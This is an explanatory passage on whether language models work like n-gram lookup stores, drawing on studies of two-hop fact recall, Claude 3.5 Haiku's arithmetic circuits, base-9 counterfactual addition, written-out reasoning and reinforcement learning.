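| Source of the two facts | Two-step accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
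| Both invented, in the same training document | Above zero |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above zero |
| One invented, one from the model's original training | About 20% |

The first row covers four models, including GPT-4o, and all of them could recall the single facts. The other rows cover Llama 3 8B.

The last row is the best evidence against a store. In this version, Llama 3 learned, for instance, that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The test questions were about Scala's creator or release year but didn't name the language. The model recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so combining them perfectly would give an accuracy of roughly 65%, but its actual accuracy was about a third of that. No document connected Nadia with the creator of Scala, so a store counted from all the training text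 would have no entry linking them.

The second row is weaker evidence because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, putting both facts in one document lets the model predict the answer directly from the subject, so it may not need the intermediate person.

The failure with two invented facts is surprising because the models had learned both. Balesni and colleagues considered that the model might store the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so that the intermediate answer would arrive too late. They trained Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order, but it still failed. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person didn't help either.

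Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on an eight-layer transformer they trained on artificial facts. The training data included every individual fact and some two-step questions. The table shows how the model did on new two-step questions.

| Facts that had appeared in two-step training questions | Result after long training |
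|---|---|
| Both facts | Perfect accuracy |
| Only the fact needed for the second step | Noticeable improvement |
| Only the fact needed for the first step | Near chance |
| Neither fact | Near chance |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model used the intermediate answer by replacing that answer's vector with one the model had computed for the same entity from a different fact. As training continued, the final answer stayed the same more often after this replacement, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model needed the information in it.

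The problem was in the upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers can retrieve the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-step question, the upper layers must also retrieve information, and the model had been trained to do this only for facts that appeared in two-step training questions. Running the same layers twice solved the problem, because the second pass could use whatever the layers had learned for the first.

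A store has no row for any of the new questions, so it would do badly on all four kinds, including the one that the transformer answered perfectly.

### Answering two-step questions from one table

A different kind of table can answer some two-step questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) studies a simple network that amounts to a table with one row of scores for each input token. The network makes a prediction by adding the rows for all the tokens in the question. The example below uses invented scores.

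| Row | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "state of" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital of" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

"Austin" scores highest because the row for "Dallas" gives it one point. But nothing in the training data connects Dallas with Austin, since the data in this example would contain only "Dallas is in Texas", "the capital of Texas is Austin" and the instruction to repeat "Texas" when given "Texas".

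Gradient descent, the usual training method, favours tables whose rows share a simple structure. The row for "Texas" has to favour both "Texas" and "Austin", and the simplest way to make the row for "Dallas" favour "Texas" also makes it favour "Austin" somewhat. Lin and colleagues prove that the network answers the two-step questions correctly if and only if its training includes the repetition task.

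The method's accuracy was near perfect when each subject had only one relation, but it fell steadily as the number of relations per subject rose to nine. GPT-2's accuracy fell in the same way, which suggests that it relied on a similar shortcut.

Lin and colleagues also looked for this shortcut in larger pretrained models. They trained the models further on single facts and then used prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention the author. The probability of the right city rose for two-step questions that the models had learned to answer, but only slightly for those they still got wrong. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models needed the direct link. The Texas experiment shows that a model did use the intermediate answer for at least one question.

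Even if the model links Dallas directly to Austin, a corpus-built store may not contain that link. If no training text mentions the two together, their count is zero. A model-captured store could contain the link, because the model formed it during training.

### Arithmetic and changed rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding two-digit numbers also includes a lookup table. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

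The second path uses what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, which work like a memorised table of one-digit sums. Such a table needs only 100 entries, while a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The first table is smaller because it looks up each number's last digit instead of its exact text. The difference is much larger for longer numbers, as in the earlier multiplication example.

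The same features are active in text that contains no visible sum. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36, although 1959 doesn't appear in the reference. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

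A corpus might well contain the reference, and a store would then also return 1995, so the answer alone can't distinguish the two methods. Intervening helps distinguish them because looking up a stored reference doesn't involve adding last digits, and the store's answer wouldn't change to 1998.

Another way to separate memory from calculation is to change the rule but keep the familiar wording. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Suppose a prompt begins by saying that all numbers are in base 9 and ends with "27 + 62 =". A store that matches only "27 + 62 =" will return 89, if it contains that sum.

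| Predictor | Expected accuracy in base 9 |
|---|---|
| A store that matches only the sum | Zero wherever the two bases give different answers |
| A system that always applies the stated rule correctly | Same as in base 10 |
| A system that sometimes gives the familiar answer | Between the two |

If a model gives the familiar answer a share s of the time, and otherwise applies the new rule with accuracy a, its accuracy is

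accuracy = (1 − s) × a

Suppose a model's accuracy on addition falls from 95% in base 10 to 60% in base 9. A model that only looked up the familiar sum would score zero on the base 9 questions. If the model applies both rules equally well, the drop implies that it relies on familiar text for about 37% of the base 9 questions. But base 9 may be harder for the model. If it applies the base 9 rule correctly only 60% of the time, that explains the whole drop without any reliance on familiar text.

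The wrong answers help to show why the model fails. If most of them are the base-10 answer, such as 89, the model is probably falling back on familiar sums. If they are scattered, the model is more likely making mistakes in the unfamiliar calculation. GPT-4's lower accuracy on Kambhampati's renamed planning puzzles is ambiguous in the same way, since it doesn't show that the model had stored the original plans.

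Making a task harder doesn't always test for familiarity. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-step questions about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt. Each prompt listed the birth years of three people and identified who else was born in the same year as each of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

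Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of this advantage. The facts and the rule were the same, so the drop probably reflects difficulty in finding and linking the facts, not a lack of familiar text. Other kinds of model did no better than guessing even without the background.

A store built from the prompt could return one of the three years and would also be right about a third of the time, so it would do as poorly on this task as many trained models. A store's failure is evidence against it as a description of a model only when the model succeeds. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine facts in a prompt, but Meta trained that model on over 15 trillion tokens, and the questions were different from those in this task.

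### Written-out reasoning

Writing out the reasoning can split a two-step question into two easier ones. Balesni and colleagues' models did well on invented facts when they reasoned in writing, but couldn't combine the same facts without it. In a typical answer, the model wrote that the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model only needs to recall where Hay was born. An n-gram store with a row for "Hay, was born in" could also supply the birthplace.

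In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proves that even linear next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that their training text includes suitable intermediate steps. Much of the difficulty then lies in having the right steps in the training text rather than in predicting each token.

The result doesn't carry over directly to n-gram stores, because Malach's predictors can use every earlier token. The question soon falls outside the context of a store with a fixed n. A store that always outputs its top token must also eventually repeat itself, because it has only finitely many contexts and continues each one the same way every time.

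Suppose the problem is (4 + 5) × 3 and the written solution is "4 + 5 = 9, 9 × 3 = 27". The table shows five of the tokens that a store with four tokens of context would have to predict.

| Next token | Last four tokens | Are those four tokens enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 + 5 = | Yes |
| × | = 9 , 9 | No |
| 3 | 9 , 9 × | No |
| = | , 9 × 3 | Yes |
| 27 | 9 × 3 = | Yes |

A store with the necessary rows can match a correct solution on at least three of these five tokens. But it can't determine that the next step is to multiply by 3, because that information is in the question. A random choice among four operations and ten digits would be right only one time in 40. A store can therefore match most of a solution's tokens without being able to produce the solution.

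Top-1 agreement on reasoning text can overstate how much the store accounts for, because each comparison gives it the correct text so far, including the tokens it failed to predict. A fairer test would also have the store generate the whole solution and would check the final answer.

The steps a model writes down aren't necessarily the ones it used to get its answer, either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They had instead found the two parallel paths inside the model. A store might predict much of that explanation because many textbooks contain similar ones, but we would learn little from this about how the model produced 95.

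A long mathematical proof would be a much harder test of whether a store can account for the order of steps. If the proof is new, a store can't have copied the whole argument from earlier text, even if most of its phrases and steps are familiar.

### Reinforcement learning and closed data

Most models that people use get further training after learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers exist only in the developer's records, so no public corpus contains them.

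Even a store counted from all these answers would miss part of what the model learned, because counting gives good and bad answers the same weight. A common form of reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving too far from its original predictions. In theory, the best result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / τ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger τ keeps the model closer to its original predictions. Suppose a model originally answers immediately 80% of the time and works through the problem the other 20%. Immediate answers score 0, worked answers score 1, and τ is 0.5. The weight of worked answers becomes 0.20 × e^2, or about 1.48, compared with 0.80 for immediate ones, so their probability rises from 20% to about 65%. A store that matched the original probabilities would still rank an immediate answer first.

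Other further training, such as training on conversations, may also widen the gap. No published study appears to have measured a model's agreement with a corpus-built store before and after reinforcement learning.

A model-captured store can include the effects of further training, because its entries come from the finished model. It still accounts poorly for instructions. If a conversation begins with "Answer only in French", that instruction may affect every later word, but it will soon fall outside the context of a store that uses only six tokens.

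When a model's training data is closed, a store counted from public text may fail only because it lacks a passage that the model was trained on. Invented facts make a more reliable test because researchers can create them after the model's original training and control the text it is trained on next.

Researchers also need access to the text the model generates. Some developers show users only a summary of the model's written reasoning. In those cases, researchers can compare the final answer with a store, but not the hidden reasoning.
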